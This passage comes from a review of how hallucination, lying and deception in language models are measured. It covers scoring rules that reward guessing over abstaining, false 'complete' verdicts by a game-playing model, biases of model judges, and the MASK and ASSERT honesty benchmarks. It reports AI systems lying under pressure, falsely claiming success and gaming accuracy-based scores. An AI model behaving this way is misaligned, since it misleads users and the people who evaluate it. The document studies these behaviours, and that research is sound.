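| Wrong answers | 10 | 40 | |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 | |
| Hallucination rate if abstentions count as hallucinations | 50% | 40% | guessing copy |
| Hallucination rate if abstentions count as truthful | 10% | 40% | abstaining copy |
| Three grades (correct / wrong / not attempted) | 50 / 10 / 40 | 60 / 40 / 0 | depends on the cost of a wrong answer |

The two copies have the same knowledge, but their ranking reverses when the grading rule changes. Using three grades avoids ranking them prematurely, but ranking them still requires a decision about how bad a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the copy that abstains scores 50 − 10L and the other scores 60 − 40L. They tie at L = 1/3, so anyone who would deduct more than a third of a point for a wrong answer should prefer the copy that abstains.

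Either two-way rule can mislead when used alone. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question states no falsehoods but is useless. Its hallucination rate is 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second. A low rate under the second rule therefore means little unless the paper also reports how many questions the model attempted.

The rule also changes which answers a detector should flag. If a model replies "I don't know" all ten times it is asked, semantic entropy is 0 and the detector predicts no hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress*, which includes semantic entropy among its detectors, would count this prediction as a miss, but it would be a success under Deng and colleagues' labels. So two papers can report different scores for the same detector on the same answers, even if every judge applies its paper's rule without error.

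The only good answer to some questions is to abstain. In one of their prompts, Valjakka and colleagues told the judge to treat any confident, specific claim as false when the reference answer was itself a refusal, such as "I have no comment". Many replies are partial answers that fall between a full answer and a refusal. If someone asks for a person's birthday and the model replies "sometime in autumn", the reply may be true and honest about what the model knows, but an equivalence judge comparing it with "30 September" would probably reject it.

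### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the treatment of abstentions distorts reports about models and is also a main reason why hallucinations persist. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

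"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains separately how hallucinations begin and why they persist. They begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has hardly seen. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, and the paper's argument about grading explains why this has not fully happened.

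Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Even a random date, with p = 1/365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, as the guessing copy did above with 60 correct answers against 50. Developers who choose between models or training methods by such scores will favour guessing, even if they don't mean to.

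Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair response containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh the incentives created by all the other benchmarks, and that the main benchmarks have to change.

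Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention earns 0, guessing pays when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L).

A benchmark meant to elicit answers only above a confidence t therefore needs a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Many school exams also penalize wrong answers. Stating the penalty in every question is less common, and it lets a model guess only when guessing is harmless.

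Labeling errors shift this threshold. Several of the ten benchmarks use a language model as grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that it may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. Suppose it accepts one wrong answer in ten and never rejects a right one. With a penalty of 1, guessing then beats abstaining when 0.1 + 0.9p exceeds 0.5, so the threshold for p falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. With no penalty, even a certainly wrong answer scores 0.1 points on average.

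*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) gives a real example of two models whose ranking depends on whether they are compared by accuracy or by errors. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. SimpleQA's three grades separate wrong answers from abstentions, but papers often report only accuracy, which the test's designers did not intend.

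Kalai and colleagues also tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the ordinary questions, the method reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the method improved every model's score.

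At a stated penalty of 0, the method also improved the score, but it worked differently there, with the model choosing the better of its two answers and never abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions, so stating the penalty in each question was not enough to make them abstain as often as they should have.

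The experiment shows which choice the scores favour, but not that benchmark scores cause models to hallucinate. Showing that would require training similar models under different grading schemes and comparing them. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strongest form of the claim. OpenAI released it even though it abstains often and has slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini as a result, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. The weaker claim, that binary grading lowers a model's score for admitting uncertainty, follows from how the scores are calculated.

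*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and extends it to training, where a reward model scores the language model's responses. If the reward model gives higher scores to long, confident text, the language model will learn to produce detailed fabrications. The paper adds little evidence about how common binary grading is, because all eight benchmarks it names are among the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined.

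Another objection is that no single penalty L is right for every question, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues accept this and propose stating the penalty openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A model can then at least adapt to it, and a good model can do well at every value. A recent scoring rule, "net score", gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider it better than plain accuracy but not suitable everywhere. In the invented example, it gives the abstaining copy 40 points and the guessing copy 20.

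Grading every answer as correct, wrong or "I don't know" is crude, even with penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues themselves call these three grades a "false trichotomy", because a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Under their scheme, a biography with nine true statements and one false one can only be graded as an error.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That conclusion depends on the labeling rule. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, and under that rule no model could bring its rate to zero, because some questions have no available answer.

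### Letting the model give a weaker verdict

In the invented example, only the scores change. An evaluation can also change the answers if it controls which verdicts a model may give. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, studied this with a text adventure. The player, a language model named GLM-5.2, searches for a hidden site with a limited number of moves. If it stops before using them all, it has to give a verdict on how the quest stands. The game program stores the quest's true state, so scoring the verdict requires no judge.

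In the first series of games, the player could declare the quest complete or unreachable. In the second series, it could also declare the quest incomplete, meaning it had not yet settled the matter. Bronder ran four identical game worlds ten times in each series.

| Outcome | Two verdicts allowed | Three verdicts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete" | 22 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| "Unreachable" | 16 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
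| "Incomplete" | not available | 28 of 40 |
| Budget ran out | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Adding a third verdict cut GLM-5.2's strong claims, meaning "complete" or "unreachable", from 38 of 40 games to 7. Every "complete" in the table is false, because a player who completes the quest wins at once and cannot then declare a verdict. An evaluator who offered only two verdicts would have concluded that GLM-5.2 habitually claims success it has not had, although the model mostly admits that it has not finished when it has three to choose from.

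These were new games, so the additional verdict could change what the model did as well as how its actions were scored, and the table can't fully separate the two effects. The player writes ordinary prose, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, translates it into moves and verdicts. In the first series, Haiku was instructed to record "unreachable" whenever "complete" did not fit. In the second, it was instructed to choose the weaker claim when in doubt. Some of the 16 "unreachable" verdicts may have been hesitant remarks that Haiku would have recorded as "incomplete" under the later instructions. Haiku also made outright mistakes. In a later series, it recorded "But I do not halt yet" as a decision to stop with the verdict "complete". Bronder adds that the company hosting GLM-5.2 may have changed the model between the first two series.

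A second test gives clearer evidence that the set-up changed the player's behaviour. Bronder added a sentence to the opening text explaining that the quest is complete only when the player marks the correct site with its token, and that declaring it complete achieves nothing. The player then tried to mark a site in 42 of 58 games, up from 4 of 59. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to none of 58, partly because the player stopped in 10 games instead of 43 and so had fewer chances to declare anything. The player won no games in either condition.

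These results come from one player model in one invented world, and the comparison of verdicts rests on 80 games. Chance also plays a large part. In the first series, three of the four worlds produced mixed outcomes when Bronder repeated them unchanged. The effect sizes may therefore not carry over to other evaluations. The new verdict, "incomplete", also has the same weakness as a rule that counts every abstention as truthful, because it can never be wrong in this game. The 28 games that ended with it do not show whether the player had judged its evidence well or had found the one verdict that carries no risk.

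## Errors of language-model judges and of reference answers

A judge with the right criterion can still give wrong labels, and many of its errors are systematic. Researchers first studied these biases in judges that rated chatbot replies, a practice that Zheng and colleagues helped establish in 2023. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges in their tests agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists biases found then and since: judges favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers with citations, even invented ones. Judges that compare two answers may also favour one because of its position, but this bias cannot affect a judge that labels one answer at a time.

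### Preference for familiar text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then chose between summaries without being told who wrote them. All three chose their own disproportionately often. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for them grew in proportion to their ability to recognise them. The researchers treat this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference. In a second test, closer to labelling, the judges rated single summaries from 1 to 5. The two GPT models again showed signs of favouring their own summaries, while Llama 2 gave all sources similar ratings.

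*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a simpler explanation of why judges favour their own writing. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict its words, as it usually can with its own writing. Judges favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, whether or not the judges had written it. If this explanation is right, a judge will probably also favour text from related models, so replacing it with another model from the same family may not remove the bias.

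A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements did not separate this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated the two by using tasks with known right answers, and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on items that the judge itself did badly on, and it shrank when the judge reasoned at length before its verdict.

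*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on labels of "correct" and "incorrect". On average, the judges it tested accepted their own false answers more often than those written by other models. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer or used a reference it had written itself, and smaller when it had a human-written one. Self-preference therefore pushes labels toward "correct" and makes the judge's own model look more truthful than other models.

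### What the judge can answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues also measured how much a judge depends on its own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Six models answered every question. Experts marked each answer three times, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because the experts had marked these models' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

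| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human reference, judge had answered correctly | Human reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

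The numbers are kappas measuring each judge's agreement with the experts, with margins of error of up to 0.14. Without a reference answer, all five judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Even the small Qwen model, when given a reference answer, agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

A judge without a reference has to work out the answer itself, and if it gets the answer wrong, it may accept a response that makes the same mistake or reject a correct one. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, stress that nothing in the verdict shows that the judge lacked the knowledge. A judge that gives ratings instead of labels tends to rate too high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale because most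 responses look strong in isolation.

Newer work also finds that a judge's accuracy depends on having a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. (Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on correct and on false answers, so 0.5 is chance.) Part of the reference answer's advantage arose because the correct answers in this test repeated it, so the judge could match the text. Comparing answers with the reference would be harder if models answered in their own words.

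### Leniency toward plausible and incomplete answers

Many language-model judges accept answers they should reject, even when given a reference answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested eleven language models as judges of answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The answers came from nine models or model versions, some of which also served as judges. The researchers deliberately chose an easy task, on which individual human annotators agreed with the majority of three for 98.5% of answers.

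They describe each judge with two probabilities. The judge gives the right label with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise labels the answer "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, whether or not it is correct. The judge therefore accepts a false answer with probability (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)P<sub>+</sub> and rejects a correct one with probability (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>+</sub>). The last two columns show these error probabilities, calculated from the published estimates.

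| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | False answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most judges lean toward "correct" when they are unsure. JudgeLM, a small model trained specifically for judging, is the exception.

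A lenient judge can overstate the hallucination rate when few answers are false, because its errors on the many correct answers then outnumber its errors on the false ones. GPT-4 Turbo accepts about 9% of false answers and rejects about 4% of correct ones. Suppose it labels 100 answers. If 20 are false, it accepts about 1.8 of them and rejects about 3.2 of the correct ones, so it reports a rate of 21.4%. If 50 are false, it accepts 4.5 and rejects 2, and reports 47.5%. The same judge would make a good model look slightly worse than it is and a poor model look slightly better.

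Thakur and colleagues also sorted one model's wrong answers by type. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. In their example, the task is to name the five Tudor monarchs, and the vague answer gives "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without the numerals that identify them. Some judges failed much simpler checks. Llama 2 70B often marked the replies "Yes" and "Sure" correct when the right answer was a name or a fact. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an irrelevant reply may evaluate the reference answer instead.

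Judges can also be too strict about incomplete answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an automated judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected some answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific, while the human raters accepted them. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient about such answers depends on whether it requires more or less detail than the human standard.

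### How high agreement can hide a wrong rate

The legal judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and most of its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. These made up 10.8% of all cases, while the reverse error made up only 0.9%. People labelled 28.0% of the answers wrong and the judge labelled 37.9% wrong, so relying on the judge would overstate GPT-4o's error rate by about a third.

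Let b be the share of all answers that the judge wrongly rejects and a the share that it wrongly accepts. Agreement is 1 − (a + b), but the error in the reported rate is b − a, so two judges with the same agreement can report very different rates. If the legal judge's errors had split evenly, its agreement would still have been 88.3% and its reported rate exactly right. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it is about 0.74 for these figures, which many researchers would consider good.

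Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern on TriviaQA, where some judges with high agreement gave scores 10 to 20 points away from the human scores. They also report gaps above 10 points for judges with more than 90% agreement, which is impossible on a single set of answers because the gap in scores cannot exceed the rate of disagreement. They recommend Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. Judges with a pi above 0.8 came within about 5 points of the human scores.

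Agreement can also be high because most of the answers have the same label, as in the invented example in the first section. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of correctness labels, but their kappa was only 0.453. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for each of the 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench.

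Judges agree closely with people under favourable conditions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with reference answers and detailed grading rules agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of sampled answers, depending on the type of question. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports kappas of up to 0.93 on TriviaQA.

A biased judge can also be good enough for ranking models. Thakur and colleagues tested a simple rule as a judge, which accepts any answer containing a reference answer. Its pi was only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Its errors were similar for every model, so they changed the models' scores more than their ranking.

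### Hedges, confident wording and length

An honest model should signal when it is unsure, but a judge may treat the signal as an error. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing that people had already marked correct or incorrect. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. GPT-4o added hedges such as "I'm not sure" to one copy of each answer and confident phrases such as "I am confident that" to another, and human annotators checked the results. Each judge saw the question, the reference and one version of the answer.

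The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge labelled correct.

| Judge | Original wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging made every judge except GPT-4 Turbo more likely to label an answer false. GPT-4o also rejected more of the 156 wrong answers when they were hedged, 88.6% instead of 82.1%. Together, these figures mean that GPT-4o would have reported a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4's original answers and 36% for the hedged ones, although the true rate was 15.6% for both. The effect was smaller on New Bing's answers, where acceptance of correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

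Confident wording left the labels unchanged or made them slightly harsher, in most cases for both wrong and correct answers. Wording barely affected human graders, whose accuracy was 87.3% on original and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. GPT-4 Turbo's results show that the effect is not inevitable. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

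The evidence on length is less clear. The preference for long answers comes from ratings of overall quality, so it may not make a long answer more likely to be labelled correct. As the previous section described, additions push labels toward "false" when the prompt asks for faithfulness to a short reference. Even under a more suitable prompt, extra material can make a judge inconsistent. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that confuse the automated grader of OpenAI's SimpleQA. One correctly named the governor of Assam in 1949 and then added his dates in office.

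### Repeated calls, prompt wording and unreadable verdicts

Haas and colleagues found these answers by having the grader mark every answer ten times at a very high sampling temperature, then reading those whose marks varied most. Besides correct answers with additions, these included nearly correct numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and partial refusals. This kind of variation has no fixed direction. It adds noise, mostly to the marks for answers that are hardest to classify.

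A language-model judge can give the same verdict repeatedly and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human ratings. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured a judge's confidence as the share of its ten repeated verdicts that agreed. On tasks with objectively right answers, the average gap between this confidence and the judge's accuracy ranged from 13 to 26 percentage points across the six main judges. These judges compared two answers at a time, so the figures may not apply to judges that label one answer at a time. Different judges can also make the same mistake. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that majority votes of several models were wrong on 19% of items in a hallucination benchmark.

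Small changes in a judge's prompt matter less than the grading criterion it contains. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, ranging from a bare 45-token request to a 301-token set of guidelines with examples. The best judges' agreement with people varied little, but most weaker judges did worse as the instructions grew longer. Smaller judges also tended to change their labels when the researchers listed the acceptable answers in a different order. Krumdick and colleagues reworded their grading prompt and found no meaningful difference.

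A grader with three labels can also miss hallucinations by counting wrong replies as abstentions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, reports that the original SimpleQA grader too often chose "not attempted" for wrong replies, including gibberish and names given when the question asked for a date. *KoSimpleQA* also labels a reply incorrect if it invents an excuse for not answering, such as a lack of clear records. The revised grader by Haas and colleagues counts "I cannot find any information" as not attempted, so the two could grade very similar replies differently.

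A program has to turn the judge's text into a label, and sometimes it can't. Krumdick and colleagues dropped Gemma 2 2B as a judge because it too often failed to produce the required format. If researchers keep such a judge, the program gives its unreadable verdicts a default label. Suppose 20% of answers are false and 5% of verdicts are unreadable, for true and false answers alike. Even if every readable verdict is right, the reported rate of false answers will be 24% if the default is "incorrect" and 19% if it is "correct". A program can also mislabel a clear verdict if it searches for the word "correct" and finds it inside "incorrect".

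### Wrong, outdated and incomplete reference answers

A judge can compare an answer with the reference perfectly and still produce a wrong label if the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 (37.5%) were incorrect or inconsistent. The inconsistent ones had correct final answers but invalid reasoning, so the share of wrong final answers was probably lower.

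To test the effect of wrong references, the judges were also given references deliberately altered to reach a different final answer in a similar style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa with the experts was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered ones. A wrong reference was worse than none, and it mostly pushed labels toward "false", because the judges rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, so checking a model's drafts may be a workable alternative to writing every reference by hand.

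People wrote the reference answers in SimpleQA, but Haas and colleagues found errors there too. They reduced its 4,326 questions to 1,000. Removing near-duplicates, balancing topics and respecting website owners' restrictions left 1,218 questions. They then compared each stored answer with its sources and with the output of models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and then 44 numerical questions for which the figures in the sources were not all within 5% of the stored answer. They also corrected some answers but did not say how many.

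The 145 removed questions are 11.9% of the 1,218, but SimpleQA's overall error rate can't be inferred from this figure. When choosing between similar questions in earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had preferred those that three leading models all got wrong. Good models are usually marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so this selection probably kept a disproportionate share of the bad references. Selecting questions for difficulty in this way could have the same effect in any benchmark.

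Cleaning the references raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The original grader had required numbers to match to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues next replaced this rule with an acceptable range for each question, which raised the score to 58.4 without removing any questions. For example, the reference answer for the number of United Nations volunteers in one year was 8,282. The original grader had rejected 8,333, which falls within the new range of 8,199 to 8,365.

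The width of the accepted range depends on the type of number. Small counts must match exactly, most medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. This keeps many reasonable answers from being marked wrong, but it can also let wrong ones through. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but the new range accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

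The revised grader also judges only the direct answer, unless the rest of the response contradicts the reference. It would therefore accept a response that correctly names the governor of Assam but gives the wrong date of departure, which the factual-correctness criterion would count as false. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, and Gemini's score fell back to 55.6. The scores before and after these revisions are similar because better labels raised the score and harder questions lowered it.

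References can also become outdated. TriviaQA is from 2017, so its stored answer to a question about who holds a record may no longer be right, and a judge that follows the reference will reject the current holder's name. Other references are incomplete. In the study of hedging, one question is when jelly beans became associated with Easter, and every stored answer is a version of "1930s". Human annotators accepted "the early 20th century", but a strict judge might not.

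Incomplete reference answers are a bigger problem when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges looking for errors in summaries flagged more correct sentences as errors when they received a reference summary. The evidence is weak because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A plausible explanation is that a good summary may include true points that the reference leaves out.

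### When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the reference

A judge may have learned an answer in training that differs from the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and asked judges to grade by the replacements, which they often failed to do. But when the replacement matched the answer a judge had already learned, the judge was nearly as accurate as with the original reference. The judges could evidently follow the procedure, and failed because they favored their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

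*Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on 50 examples that people also labelled. It suggests that the problem may grow with newer models, because GPT-5.2's performance fell most steeply in the paper's broader tests of conflicts between a supplied text and a model's memory. This remains a prediction because those tests did not measure judging directly.

Whether overruling the reference harms the label depends on whether the judge or the reference is right. If the reference correctly says "Portugal" and the judge overrules it in favor of "Spain", the label will be wrong. If the dataset has stored "Spain" by mistake, a judge that overrules it will mark a correct answer as correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge do this with one of their altered references, but when judges accepted an answer that contradicted a wrong reference, it was mostly because of reasoning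 errors, such as stating that the answer and the reference agreed when they did not.

When a judge disagrees with the reference answer, a more knowledgeable judge will be right more often, but its labels will also be harder to interpret. Some will record whether an answer agrees with the dataset and others whether it agrees with the judge, and a label of "correct" or "false" does not show which. Asking the judge to report these conflicts separately would let a person check the reference and keep the judge from silently replacing it.

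## Labels for lying and deception

A fact check can show that a statement is false, but whether it is a lie also depends on the model's belief and, under some definitions, its intent. Software can read the statement directly, but it has to infer the belief from the model's other replies. If it assesses intent at all, it has to infer that from the situation.

### How MASK labels a lie

The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, has 1,500 examples. Each contains a proposition with one open value, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", and a prompt that puts pressure on the model to state the wrong value. People wrote these prompts around tasks such as press statements and grant proposals, where a falsehood could mislead real readers. The labeling has four steps:

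1. The model replies to the pressure prompt.
2. Without the pressure, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two questions about related details.
3. A judge reads each reply and records which value it commits to, if any. "Some people say" counts as no commitment, but "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a definite claim.
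4. A program compares the recorded values. If the neutral answers agree with each other and the reply under pressure contradicts them, the label is "lie".

The judge doesn't decide whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues found that asking a judge to compare the statement with the belief directly gave unreliable results. They use the true poverty rate only for a separate accuracy score, which compares the belief with the facts, so it doesn't affect the lie label.

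Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring intent, but no step checks for it. Instead, they assume intent by choosing situations in which a false reply would plausibly deceive someone. In one of the six types of scenario, they also assume what the model believes. They ask it no neutral questions there because the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, supplies the relevant facts.

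Ren and colleagues checked the labels by repeating every step of the judge's work by hand on 150 examples. Their labels matched the judge's 86.4% of the time. They don't give the direction of the errors, so a reported lying rate could be off by anything from zero to almost 14 points. The 150 examples also cover some 30 models, and about five examples per model is too few to show whether the judge overcounts lies more for some models than for others. Small gaps, such as the one between GPT-4o's lying rate of 44.5% and DeepSeek-R1's 42.9%, are therefore weak evidence that one model lies more than another.

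As a second check, Ren and colleagues sent GPT-4o a follow-up message after it had replied under pressure. They designed the message to release the model from its role and asked whether its last answer had been true. Excluding evasive replies, the model's admissions and denials matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of cases.

### Models without a stable belief

If a model's answers to neutral prompts contradict each other, the MASK benchmark labels the example "no belief" and doesn't count a lie, whatever the model says when a prompt pressures it to lie. This rule follows from MASK's definition of lying, which requires a model to contradict its own belief. But the honesty score is the share of all examples on which the model did not lie, so a "no belief" example counts the same as an honest answer.

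The table shows the effect on five models. "Neither" combines examples without a belief and examples on which the model evaded the question. The last column, calculated from the published rates, leaves both out.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
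| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the lowest lying rate of any model tested, but it is wrong or has no clear belief on 77% of the propositions. Among clear cases, it lies about half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies least. The last column is too harsh on models that evade, because declining to answer is a way of not lying.

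Ren and colleagues tried a narrower correction that removes only the examples without a belief. Under the original rule, the rank correlation between a model's training compute and its honesty score was −0.60, so models trained with more compute tended to lie more. After the correction, the correlation was still negative but weaker. Under a stricter test, which counts a model as lying on an example if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correction removed the correlation. Larger models are no more honest under any of these rules, but the stronger claim that they lie more depends partly on how the benchmark treats examples without a belief.

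### One set of transcripts, three judges

Another approach is to define deception without reference to belief or intent. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft system for auditing AI models, counts a conversation as deceptive if the model misrepresents something that matters to the user's understanding or decisions. The definition excludes clearly signalled fiction and role-play. The judge compares what the model said with the documents, tool outputs and other facts supplied for the scenario. Fogliato and colleagues considered but rejected limiting the definition to intentional falsehoods, because intent cannot be determined from a transcript alone.

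The main experiment audits OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which converses for up to six turns with a user simulated by xAI's Grok 4.3, across 120 scenarios. The scenarios combine six kinds of misrepresentation with four situations, such as a user stating a false premise or challenging a contradiction. A judge checks each transcript against ten criteria. Six prohibit certain behaviors, such as inventing a source, and four require others when the conversation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty. A transcript passes only if it meets every criterion that applies.

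When GPT-5.5 also served as the judge, 82% of the transcripts passed. Fogliato and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two other judges, and 80% passed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 95% with Grok 4.3. They then had Claude and Grok hold conversations in the same 120 scenarios, and had all three models judge every transcript.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under audit | Opus 4.7 under audit | Grok 4.3 under audit |
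|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The ranking of the systems changes with the judge, and GPT-5.5 comes first, second or last. Opus 4.7 trails GPT-5.5 by 18 points in the first row and leads it by 17 in the second. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rank their own system first, as expected from self-preference, but Grok 4.3 does not. Three judges are too few to separate self-preference from other differences in what each judge flags.

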